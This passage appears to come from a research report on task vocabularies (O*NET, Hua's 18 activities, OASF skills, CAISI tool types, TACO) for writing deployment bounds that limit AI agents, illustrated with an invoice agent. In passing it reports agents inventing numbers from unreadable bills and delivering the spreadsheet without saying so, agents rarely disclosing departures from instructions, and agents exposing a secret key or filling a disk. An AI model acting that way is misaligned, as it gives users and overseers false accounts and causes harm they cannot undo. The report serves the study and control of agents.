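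In one run, a single program clicked a button to generate contracts, checked the resulting files, and then clicked a second button to create email drafts. A person's job description might well list preparing contracts and writing to clients as separate tasks, but both are in one entry in the agent's log.

The strict rule requires every label on an action to be in the bound. If a coder gives the program both labels and either is outside the bound, the rule blocks the whole program, including the permitted half. The coder also has to label the program before it runs, because one who reads the log the next morning is too late to block anything. Checking each request the program makes to other software works better, since even a long program has to go through the mail server to send a message, and the server can reject the request.

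Zhou and colleagues also make the model state each program's purpose before the program runs. In one case, the model briefly explained that a 64-line program would update the status of 29 sales leads and preserve the customers' original details. An auditor could choose a task label from that statement without reading the code. But the statement is the agent's own account, and the 2025 agents that Wang, Shao and colleagues studied rarely disclosed when they had departed from their instructions. An auditor would therefore need to compare a sample of statements with what the programs changed.

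A deployer can also split one task among several agents. Zhou and colleagues describe systems in which a coordinating agent sends some parts of a task to an agent that operates the screen and others to an agent that writes code. These systems divide work by interface, which O\*NET, ESCO and ISCO do not. Dividing a task by function causes a different problem. If every agent that handles part of a complaint has permission to "resolve customer complaints", the agent that reads the mail is also allowed to pay refunds.

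The deployer could avoid this by attaching the task label to the whole group and giving each agent its own tool permissions. Somebody would still have to check that the parts fit together. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that when one part of a piece of work is handed to AI, that part becomes more efficient but loses "fit with the whole task", and recommends reviewing the part against the goal of the whole. A clerk who handles the complaint alone does this almost without noticing, but in a group of agents it has to be somebody's explicit responsibility.

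### What published instruction files can show

People who publish instruction files for their agents have already decided how to divide the work. If these files closely matched O\*NET tasks, that would suggest that the units used to describe human work suit agents fairly well. *Who Delegates to AI?* compares the files with the tasks but doesn't count how many files match a task.

Its August 2026 version used files from the Manus Skills Marketplace, which collects them from public repositories, mainly on GitHub. From 117,887 distinct files, the researchers removed those without instructions or with a description under 100 characters, which left 56,532. GPT-4o mini then removed files that weren't in English or had nothing to do with work, such as a home recipe manager. About 5% failed this test, but the model accepted any "tool usage" as work, so passing doesn't show that a file corresponds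 to a task in some occupation. A later version uses 887,568 files from GitHub and reports that the smaller collection gives closely consistent results.

The researchers scored the similarity of every file's description to every O\*NET task with the same cosine measure that the European Commission used for its crosswalk. For an occupation j, the index is

index(j) = Σₜ wⱼₜ × s̄ₜ

where s̄ₜ is the average similarity of task t to all the files, and wⱼₜ is the task's share of importance in the occupation. The weights for each occupation add up to one.

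Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons lowest, at 0.041. Roofers, dental hygienists, tire builders and bartenders were also near the bottom. These low-scoring jobs require manual work, so their scores are little evidence of how agents divide office work.

The averaging hides exact matches. Suppose 1,000 of the 887,568 files described a task perfectly, with a similarity of 1, and all the others had a similarity of 0.1. The average would be

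0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000 / 887,568 ≈ 0.101

so a thousand perfect matches would hardly show. This does little harm when the aim is to rank occupations. It means that a low score can't tell a deployer whether an agent for the task exists, and a high score can't show that any file covers the task from start to finish.

The study also uses only short descriptions of the files' purposes, not the instructions inside them, and it acknowledges that an agent may break up or order a task quite differently from a person. For a more direct test, researchers could draw 500 of the files, have coders read the full instructions, and record whether each file covers part of an O\*NET task, one whole task, several tasks or none. If most files covered one whole task, the fear that agents divide work differently from O\*NET would look exaggerated.

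### The user's goal and the AI's action

The evidence is better for a different mismatch, between what a user wants and what the AI does in response. *Working with AI* used a representative sample of about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. GPT-4o summarised the user's goal and the AI's action separately, then labelled each of the 332 intermediate work activities as matching the goal, the action, both or neither.

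The average conversation had about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. In 40% of conversations, the two sides had no activity in common. In 96%, more activities appeared on only one side than on both. For example, if a user asks how to repair a pump, the user's goal is to repair it, while the AI explains or teaches.

Some of the 40% may be labelling error. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.51 between two people labelling the same conversations and 0.40 between people and the software. *Working with AI* attributes the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities. The bigger reservation is that chatbots in 2024 could mostly only talk. An agent that books a flight does what its user wanted, so goals and actions may overlap more for agents. But users' goals and the AI's actions still differed in 2026. In the workplace conversations studied in *AI in the Enterprise*,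 users' goals leaned towards gathering data, financial work and administration, while Copilot's actions leaned towards advising, assisting and providing information.

A bound that doesn't state whether it limits the user's goal or the AI's actions could fail completely. In one of the conversations where the two don't overlap, the bound might list exactly the activities in the user's goal. An auditor who applied that list to the AI's actions would find no permitted activity among them and would reject them all under both the strict and the loose rule, even though the AI only helped with permitted work.

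Listing only the AI's actions carries the opposite risk. A bank might let its agent explain the bank's payment checks, which would help both a customer whose transfer has failed and a thief who wants the next transfer to get through. The action has the same label in both cases, even though the users' goals differ.

If a bound uses labels for purposes and tool permissions for means, its labels should therefore describe the goal the agent serves. That goal comes from the person who makes the request or, if the agent runs every night without a request, from the deployer, who can write it down in advance. A coder then doesn't need to label each summary or explanation along the way, as long as the tools involved can't do anything the deployer wants to forbid.

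### The same steps in another role

Suppose an agent compiles a table of sales figures from the reports of twelve branches. If the table is the last step of an analysis, the agent might reasonably correct an obvious typing error and estimate a missing month, with a note. In an audit, those changes would ruin the work, because the auditor is looking for the error and the missing month. Yet opening the reports, copying the numbers and adding them up look the same in both cases.

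*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a table compiled for an analysis or an audit to explain an argument by the sociologist Andrew Abbott. In a 1988 book on the professions, Abbott treated the division of labour as a division of authority over kinds of problem. The same problem can come up in several occupations or move from one to another. How an occupation classifies the problem partly determines what the task is and by what standard others judge it. On this view, a list of steps can't fully identify a task, because the role is part of the task.

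Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that people don't carry out a plan as a machine runs a program. They use it as one resource among others and decide what to do from the materials and circumstances in front of them. Hua and colleagues illustrate this with grant reviews. A reviewer who receives a prepared file starts with evidence that somebody else has selected, while one who searches a whole archive must also select the evidence. Hua and colleagues also distinguish an assessment that the decision-maker writes from one that an assistant drafts for the decision-maker.

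A deployer can therefore change an agent's task without changing the label. An agent that may "review grant applications" might start with a folder of ten documents. If someone later gives it a search tool and access to the archive, it also has to decide which evidence to consider. The label still fits, so a second party who reads only the label wouldn't know that the task had changed.

Abbott's point is easier to accommodate than Suchman's. Each O\*NET task statement belongs to an occupation, so a bound that cites the statement's ID also identifies the role, unlike one that cites a detailed work activity. The declaration could also name the role directly, as in "compiles tables for the internal audit, and reports discrepancies without correcting them". Naming the role helps less when one agent works for both the analysts and the auditors, because the log then has to record which role the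 agent had at the time.

Suchman's argument rules out a bound that fixes the whole course of the work, because no declaration can describe every circumstance that might affect what an agent does next. A narrower bound is still possible, since a company can forbid its agent to change source records without predicting how the agent will build the table. Suchman and Abbott wrote about people, long before anyone used AI agents, and their arguments are stronger against treating a label as a complete description of the work than against using it as a limit.

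### Can a bound limit the result and leave the steps free?

If steps vary so much between people, models and interfaces, a deployer might do better to leave them unspecified. An employment contract usually describes a job and leaves most of the method to the employee. An employer who wants the monthly accounts by Friday rarely cares whether the bookkeeper uses a spreadsheet formula or a calculator. Specifying every keystroke would prevent the bookkeeper from finding a better way.

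The case for describing tasks by their results is even stronger for agents, because their methods change with each new model while the customer still wants the same accounts. Someone else can inspect those accounts without understanding thousands of lines of code. The comparison by Wang, Shao and colleagues also supports this, because agents and people followed the same broad stages of work and differed mainly in the details. On this view, it is an advantage that task statements leave out the steps, since a sentence written for people in 2010 can still describe what an agent should deliver today.

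*OSWorld 2.0* is designed to give credit for different valid solutions. It scores the final state of the computer and its files, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and doesn't require agents to reach them in a fixed order. In one task, agents succeeded either by using the on-screen interface or by editing the underlying data directly.

This works when somebody can state the result precisely, check it fully, and reject it before it has any effect outside the agent's workspace. A slide deck made from a copy of last year's sales data meets these conditions fairly well. If the slides are wrong, a person can delete them, and it doesn't matter how the agent made them.

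It is hard to check an agent's work fully. Hua and colleagues audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work, and found 13 in which an agent could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test. One task was to write a script that uploads a list of users. Its six tests checked that the script ran and put a non-empty file in the right place, but none compared the file with the list. One extra check caught three altered scripts that had passed all six tests.

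An agent may exploit such a gap even if nobody planned it. In the 2025 workflow study, one agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. The spreadsheet looked like what the user had ordered. The remedy here is to check the spreadsheet against the bills, and the deployer still wouldn't need to prescribe how the agent reads them.

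A better check of the finished work doesn't help when an intermediate step causes the harm. *OSWorld 2.0* added checks for side effects to some of its tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project to a code-sharing service and exposed a secret access key contained in one of the files. In another, an agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained but still downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task, which filled the disk. Judging the uploaded project or the mixed audio wouldn't reveal the damage, and deleting the key afterwards wouldn't make it secret again.

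When someone reads a colleague's medical file to answer a harmless question, or emails a customer list to an outside service for formatting, the harm is also done before there is a result to inspect. The same is true of a payment that nobody can reverse, even if the ledger balances at the end of the day.

The comparison with employment doesn't really support limiting only an agent's results, either. Employees choose their methods within many rules about conduct. The law forbids them to steal, company policy restricts what they may read, and they can lose their jobs. Most also have a sense of what no reasonable employer would want, which is why contracts can be short. A deployer can't assume that an agent will recognize the same unwritten limits.

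A useful test for whether the bound has to cover a step is whether the deployer would object to that step even if the final result were perfect. The bound can ignore the choice of Python over Excel, since nobody would object to it, but it has to cover publishing the access key. For the invoice agent, it also has to cover changing a supplier's bank details, even if every invoice is matched correctly.

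The deployer can let the agent work freely inside a restricted workspace instead of listing harmful steps. The workspace holds a copy of the project without keys, caps disk use and has no connection to the outside. A person or fixed software, separate from the agent, then decides what may leave. A broad task label is fairly safe here, because the label limits what the agent delivers and the workspace limits what it can touch along the way. Agents that must act on live systems while they work, such as one that pays refunds while the customer waits, can't work like this, so their limits have to apply to each individual step.

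## Do vocabularies made for agents do better?

O\*NET, ESCO and ISCO describe people's jobs, and several groups have tried to write vocabularies that suit AI agents better. Some regrouped or split O\*NET's tasks. Others started from software and listed what a model or its tools can do.

A vocabulary can describe an agent, advertise it or limit it, and most of these groups meant theirs only to describe and advertise. An overly broad label does little harm in a directory of agents, where a customer loses ten minutes on the wrong product, but it is a serious fault in a deployment bound.

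### Eighteen activities from O\*NET's tasks

Hua and colleagues wanted a common set of labels to describe the work in agent benchmarks, and they decided against O\*NET's own levels of work activities. They argue that the intermediate and detailed levels are too fine for people to label benchmarks consistently, and that the generalized level organises work in a way that doesn't match their approach. They wanted to group tasks by how the work transforms its materials and what it produces. So they went back to the 18,796 task statements in O\*NET 30.2 and narrowed them down:

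1. They kept occupations that need medium to extensive preparation, which left 12,611 statements.
2. With help from GPT-5.5, they removed 147 statements that were mainly about physical labour, performance or routine clerical duties, which left 12,464.
3. They applied a stricter filter that excluded 4,126 more, then restored 34 about scheduling, which left 8,372.

A language model rewrote each remaining statement without the vocabulary of its field. The researchers turned the rewritten statements into vectors, as the European Commission did for its crosswalk, and used software that found 108 clusters of similar tasks. More than half of the statements (4,487) didn't clearly belong to any cluster, so the software assigned them provisionally for the researchers to review.

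The researchers grouped the 108 clusters into broader activities over four rounds. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a set of labels and the researchers judged it. They rejected the first three sets, which had 38, 39 and 16 activities. The fourth had 19, which they reduced to 18 by merging a cluster of clinical support tasks into another activity. Another team could reasonably have settled on 12 or 40. The 18 activities are analysis, administration, design, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, teaching, procedure-execution, representation, coordination, creative-production, fabrication, appraisal, advising, investigation, emergency-response, self-study and rule-enforcement.

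To check the labels, the researchers gave two independent reviewers 18 cards with examples of tasks. The reviewers recognised 15 and 16 of the activities without seeing the definitions, and both matched all 18 once they had them. Their average ratings for how well the tasks on each card belonged together were 3.8 and 4.1 out of 5. A different clustering method only partly reproduced the groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 (1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance).

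The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the examples by hand and a reviewer who was sure of 17 cards could place the last by elimination. Coding real work was harder. When a second author described three benchmark tasks without seeing the first author's answers, two of the three activity labels matched only in part. The researchers then clarified their definitions, but a third author still differed on one of the three. Three tasks is a tiny sample, but coding them is closer to an auditor's job than sorting cards is.

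The boundary between procedure-execution and record-keeping was also weak in the checks. This affects the invoice agent, because posting an invoice to the ledger both follows a set procedure and updates a record. If the bound permitted only one of the two activities, two auditors could disagree about whether the same entry was allowed.

*The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents*, the project's web page, reports a check against 5,826 ESCO skills. Each is essential for at least one managerial, professional or technical occupation (ISCO's first three major groups). The researchers could assign 5,730 of the skills (98%) to one of the 18 activities. Many of the other 96 describe personal traits, subject knowledge, perception or language ability. Labels as broad as "administration" make such a high share likely. The check also left out skills that are essential only for clerks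 (ISCO's fourth major group), so it doesn't show how well the labels fit clerical work such as the invoice agent's.

The invoice agent would need about four of the activities.

| Activity | Definition | O\*NET tasks | What the finished work should show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Check a current state against rules, standards, or specifications | 963 | The standard, the items checked and the findings |
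| Record-keeping | Create, update, store, or retrieve canonical organizational records | 882 | Which fields changed, the source and the version |
| Procedure-execution | Carry out a prescribed procedure according to a standard | 735 | The required steps taken and any deviations |
| Representation | Speak or act on behalf of an organization, client, or role | 615 | The authority to act and any commitments made |

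Together these cover 3,195 of the 12,464 tasks, or about a quarter, whereas the bound with three detailed activities permitted at most 101. Record-keeping alone would let the agent change a supplier's bank details and open an account for a new supplier. The 18 activities are therefore much too broad to limit this agent.

The last column of the table could help an auditor more than the labels do. In it, Hua and colleagues list what each activity has to preserve so that the next person can inspect or use the work. O\*NET's task records have no such field. If a declaration included these requirements, a change of bank details would at least leave a record of what changed and which email prompted it, even if the label wrongly allowed the change.

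A bound would also have to include each activity's definition. The project page defines fabrication as making, installing or maintaining a physical asset, while the paper defines it as planning or supervising that work. Both give the same count of 505 tasks.

### Dividing tasks more finely

Denain, Kwon and Ho make the opposite complaint about O\*NET in a proposal from the research organisation Epoch AI for tracking the automation of AI research. They argue that O\*NET's tasks are too broad. The nearest occupation to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That could describe almost everything an AI engineer does.

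Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks from a literature review and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining hardware and keeping models available to users. Each task has a rating from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt.

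The list describes what AI does in research, so Epoch AI split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Someone writing a bound would instead split a task wherever a deployer might want to permit one part and forbid another. For example, "Monitoring runs" includes watching a run, catching problems and fixing them. A lab might want an agent to report a fault at night but leave the repair to an engineer, even if AI learned to do both in the same month. To set that limit, the lab would have to choose among the narrower tasks under that heading.

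Hua and colleagues needed a small set of labels that people could tell apart, and Epoch AI needed to see each part of one profession separately. Their complaints about O\*NET can both be true, because O\*NET has to cover the whole economy and can't be ideal for both purposes.

Cai and colleagues built an ontology, a formal map of activities and their relationships. It has 39,603 activities, including atomic ones made by splitting O\*NET's tasks, and a median depth of nine levels. At the top, "Act" divides into acting on information, acting on physical objects and interacting with others. They used the ontology to classify 13,275 AI applications from a public catalogue, placing each under the most specific activity that included its main function. About 92% of the applications fell under 6.8% of the activities.

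The ontology describes the market for AI products, but its structure would be useful in a bound on what an agent may do. It puts creating information and modifying it in separate branches, so a deployer might be able to let an agent add ledger entries without letting it change old ones. It also lists "Authorize" as a separate activity, whereas O\*NET combines approval and payment in one task, "Approve and pay bills", so a deployer must allow both or neither.

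Cai and colleagues also allow exceptions to broad labels. They assume that if AI can do an activity, it can probably do the narrower activities beneath it, unless someone has recorded otherwise. They compare this to mammals, which mostly bear live young although the platypus lays eggs. A deployer could use the same idea to permit a broad label and exclude parts of it. If B is the set of permitted labels and E is the set of exceptions, the agent may do

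↓B ∖ ↓E

which means everything at or below a permitted label, minus everything at or below an exception. This also gives a clear answer for an activity with two parents, such as "Transfer information", which belongs under both acting on information and interacting with others. If either parent is an exception, the activity is forbidden.

A deployer could do this with O\*NET too, for instance by permitting "Execute financial transactions", which covers 140 tasks, and excluding payroll. But the exceptions form a list of prohibitions inside the allow-list, and somebody has to think of every one.

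### Skills for finding an agent

The vocabularies that start from software have a more commercial purpose. The open-source project AGNTCY maintains the Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF) so that developers can describe their agents in a common format and other people can find them. Each agent's record lists its name, version, authors, skills (what it can do, such as summarising text) and domains (the fields it works in, such as finance).

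Muscariello and Polic (2026), in *Agent Directory Service*, explain that the skills need a fixed list because one publisher may write "sentiment analysis" and another "opinion mining", and a keyword search would then miss one of the agents. A search for a broad skill can also include the narrower skills beneath it. Reading a bound downwards through a hierarchy works the same way, but an unwanted search result does little harm.

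Bick and colleagues found that a single O\*NET label often combines a basic activity with its purpose. Separating skills from domains helps with this problem. For example, a coder who sees an agent correcting a contract could record editing as the skill and law as the domain.

However, an OASF record keeps skills and domains in two separate lists. If an agent has three skills and two domains, a reader can't tell which of the six combinations its developer meant. A hospital might want an agent to summarise medical notes and search financial records, but not search medical notes. A bound on the agent's tasks would have to list the permitted pairs of skill and domain.

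Skills and domains have numbers as well as names. In AGNTCY's *Taxonomy of AI Agent Skills*, natural language generation is 102 and text summarisation, a skill within it, is 10202. The number alone can be ambiguous. In that list 10702 is the skill "Problem Solving", but in a sample record in the blog post *Understanding AGNTCY* it is the domain "data security". In Muscariello and Polic's sample record, 10201 is sentiment analysis, but in the skill list it is text completion. To avoid confusion, a program should compare the number with the name. The OASF server can translate between them.

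According to AGNTCY's *Records and Validation*, a directory whose operator has switched on validation checks each record against the schema, the published definition of what a record may contain. It rejects any record that includes a skill or domain the schema doesn't define. Each accepted record has an identifier computed from its contents, so any edit produces a different identifier. An auditor could use the identifier to confirm that a declaration is the one the deployer originally published.

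The validation checks that a record uses terms from the schema, but not that they describe the agent accurately. The documentation's example is an agent that can send and receive emails. Its record lists only search, summarisation and document retrieval as skills, all of which are terms from the schema. That may be good enough for a directory, where a buyer can read the description, but an allow-list based on those skills would not permit the agent to send email.

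OASF handles revision better than O\*NET in some ways. Every record includes its schema version, so pinning a release is normal practice. AGNTCY's *Releases* shows updates to versions 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 on 6 March 2026, and API Evangelist's *OASF Schema API* lists all three as still available alongside 1.1. By contrast, O\*NET's web service returns only the latest database.

New terms can also arrive much faster than in O\*NET. Under AGNTCY's *OASF Contribution Guide*, anyone can propose a skill, and the maintainers try to review proposals within ten days. But the process includes nothing comparable to O\*NET's survey of workers.

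A company can also run its own version of OASF with extra skills. It can still accept records from the official version, but only directories with the same additions can accept its new records. This makes the drawback of local wording visible, which seems better than letting two companies use one word for different things.

The directory software also lets an operator run a new rule in "shadow" mode, which logs the records the rule would refuse but lets them through. A deployer could test a new bound this way for a week, find the ordinary jobs it would block, and correct the labels before enforcing the bound.

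### Tools and what they can change

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classified tools instead of skills. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, presents two taxonomies from a workshop with about 140 experts.

The first taxonomy sorts tools by what they let a model do:

- **Perception** covers sensors, such as databases, internet search and voice input.
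- **Reasoning** covers planning, analysis and the management of resources such as memory.
- **Action** covers logging in, using a computer, running code, connecting to other software, controlling physical equipment, and interacting with people or other agents.

This includes some work that O\*NET lacks. Starting a sub-agent is a form of interaction with agents, and compressing old records to save memory would probably count as resource management. Stein's coders also agreed fairly well when they sorted tools by these three purposes.

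The second taxonomy combines what a tool may change with how far its surroundings can be trusted. NIST gives an example for each combination.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | Looking up a company's documents | Using one application | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching on the open internet | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

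The invoice agent may write only within limits and reads emails from outside the company, so it belongs with the browser agent. None of the O\*NET, ESCO or ISCO labels considered for its bound contained this information, which matters because the false email about a supplier's new bank details comes from outside the company, an untrusted source.

NIST intends the taxonomies to help developers tell customers what their agents can do, and to help researchers report faults. The second taxonomy describes limits, but a deployer still has to impose them through software. Its categories are also coarse. For example, "constrained write" could mean a payment cap of €50 or €5 million.

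Workshop participants suggested other ways to classify tools, including by whether an action is reversible, how easily someone can monitor it and how much discretion the agent has. Some thought combining several taxonomies would work better than choosing one. That view is consistent with the finance scheme of Hsu and colleagues, which keeps autonomy, conditions, actions and controls separate.

### A building trade's own codes

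Agents that call one another through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) have agent cards, short files that give each agent's name, skills and web address. Pelles AI's *Agent Card Extensions* describes TACO, an extension for construction. TACO adds the agent's trade, such as electrical or plumbing, and the type of task each skill performs, such as producing a cost estimate.

TACO also reuses CSI MasterFormat, a North American classification that sorts construction work into numbered divisions. An agent whose card lists divisions 22 and 23 works on plumbing (22) and on heating and ventilation (23). Contractors who already use these numbers in specifications and bids can read the card without learning a new vocabulary.

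The sample card is for an agent that estimates mechanical work. The agent accepts a list of materials in one named format and returns an estimate in another. Someone checking its work could therefore see whether it produced an estimate, without interpreting a task statement.

The card also lists "scopes", such as "taco:trade:mechanical" and "taco:task:estimate". A scope is usually a named permission that one program requests before it uses another, so TACO comes closest of these vocabularies to limiting an agent by task. But the agent offers the scopes to its callers, so they seem to govern what a caller may ask for. A contractor would need separate permissions to control what the agent could change in its project management software.

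Software that doesn't understand the construction fields ignores them. This is sensible when the fields advertise an agent, since a general directory can still list it. But if the fields limited what the agent may do, ignoring them would be dangerous, because the software would act as if there were no limits.

van Bussel (2026), in *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)*, proposes a safer rule for one kind of limit. An ACPM profile can include conditions on when an agent may pass work to another agent or accept it. If a program can't interpret a condition, it must refuse the handover. Any format for deployment bounds should probably do the same with a label it doesn't recognise.

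Even so, van Bussel describes the profiles as "claims, not contracts". A developer can claim the highest of five trust levels without supplying evidence, and whoever relies on the profile has to verify it. Agent cards and OASF skills need the same caution, because the publisher chooses the labels and wants to attract customers.

### The invoice agent in the new terms

AGNTCY's skills seem the most natural choice for a bound, since they have numbers, definitions and a published schema. An early version has 33 skills in 11 groups, all about language. The table gives the closest label from AGNTCY and two other vocabularies for each of the invoice agent's steps.

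| Step | AGNTCY skill | Hua's activity | CAISI tool type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the invoice | Fact Extraction (10301) | Record-keeping | Sensor |
| Find the order | Document and Passage Retrieval (10305) | Record-keeping | Sensor |
| Match the two | Fact and Claim Verification (10703) | Inspection | Analysis |
| Post to the ledger | None | Record-keeping or procedure-execution | Software extension |
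| Schedule the payment | None | Procedure-execution | Software extension |
| Email the supplier | Dialogue Generation (10204), for the wording | Representation | Software extension |

These four skills describe the agent's reading and writing quite well, but none of them describes the steps that move money or change records. Suppose an auditor accepts an action only if a permitted skill covers all of it. The auditor would then reject changing bank details, writing a script or opening an account, as the company wants. But the auditor would also reject the approved payment and the ledger entry, so the agent couldn't do its job. The email is doubtful, because composing a message is different from sending it.

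An auditor could instead label only the language processing in each action. Changing a supplier's bank details would then count as extracting facts from an email, and the bound would permit the change. The O\*NET versions also left many requests undecided, but they had labels for payments.

OASF has added categories since that early list, but the email agent's record, which uses version 1.0.0, includes no skill for sending a message. Skills of this kind help someone choose an agent for its abilities but provide little information about what it is authorized to do.

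The CAISI types fail for a different reason, which is that posting an entry, making a payment and sending an email all use software extensions. A bound written in these types therefore can't permit one without the others. To separate them, it would have to name the actual tools and their limits, as the invoice agent's tool permissions already do.

On the six tests for a vocabulary, each of the new lists has a different weakness.

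| Test | Hua's 18 activities | OASF skills | CAISI tools | TACO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers the work | Most professional work | Language processing, in the early list | Almost any tool | Construction only |
| Coders agree | On chosen examples, less on real cases | No figures | Fairly well on three purposes | No figures |
| Broad permissions are clear | No | No, hierarchy is for searching | No | Partly, through scopes |
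| Identifiers survive revision | Names only | Numbers with a schema version | Names only | Names and MasterFormat numbers |
| Units match agent work | Purposes | Steps in processing text | Tools | Jobs that builders order |
| Shows what the agent may touch | No | No | Partly | File formats and platforms |

CAISI's read and write categories supply information that task labels lack, so they could complement O\*NET well. They can't replace it, because they don't show why an agent is reading a record or making a payment. TACO covers both the action and its purpose better than the others, but only for one industry.

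### What a deployer would give up

O\*NET is slow, but the US government maintains it, surveys workers for it and keeps its old releases. The newer lists depend on companies, volunteers or small research teams, and could become unavailable. In October 2026, the official copy of a benchmark that Hua and colleagues were auditing returned access errors, so they had to use a copy from another website. If the same happened to the vocabulary a bound uses, an auditor might be unable to look up what the agent was allowed to do.

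Storing the definitions with the declaration would preserve the old meaning, but somebody still has to add new terms and settle disputes about existing ones. The proposals by van Bussel and by Muscariello and Polic are IETF drafts, which are not standards and expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

Links to employment data are easier to do without. Economists use them to estimate how many people do a task and what those people earn, but a deployer doesn't need to know this before letting an agent match invoices. A government would need them more if it wanted to compare agents' permissions with changes in employment. It could use the 18 activities for this, because Hua and colleagues kept the O\*NET identifier and ratings of each underlying task, but OASF's skills have no such link.

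The value of legal familiarity is harder to judge. Public bodies in the EU already know ESCO from job matching, but that experience wouldn't settle whether "handle financial transactions" lets an agent pay a supplier. In a dispute, an official list may provide a public definition to start from, but a court would still have to interpret it.

MasterFormat may be familiar in a more useful way, because contractors already use it to divide up the work they are paid for. An accounts department could likewise list the codes of the ledger accounts its agent may post to. Some countries, including France, have a standard chart of accounts. A permission such as "Process invoices for payment, accounts for office supplies only" would still need a spending cap, but the accounting software could check the account code on every entry.
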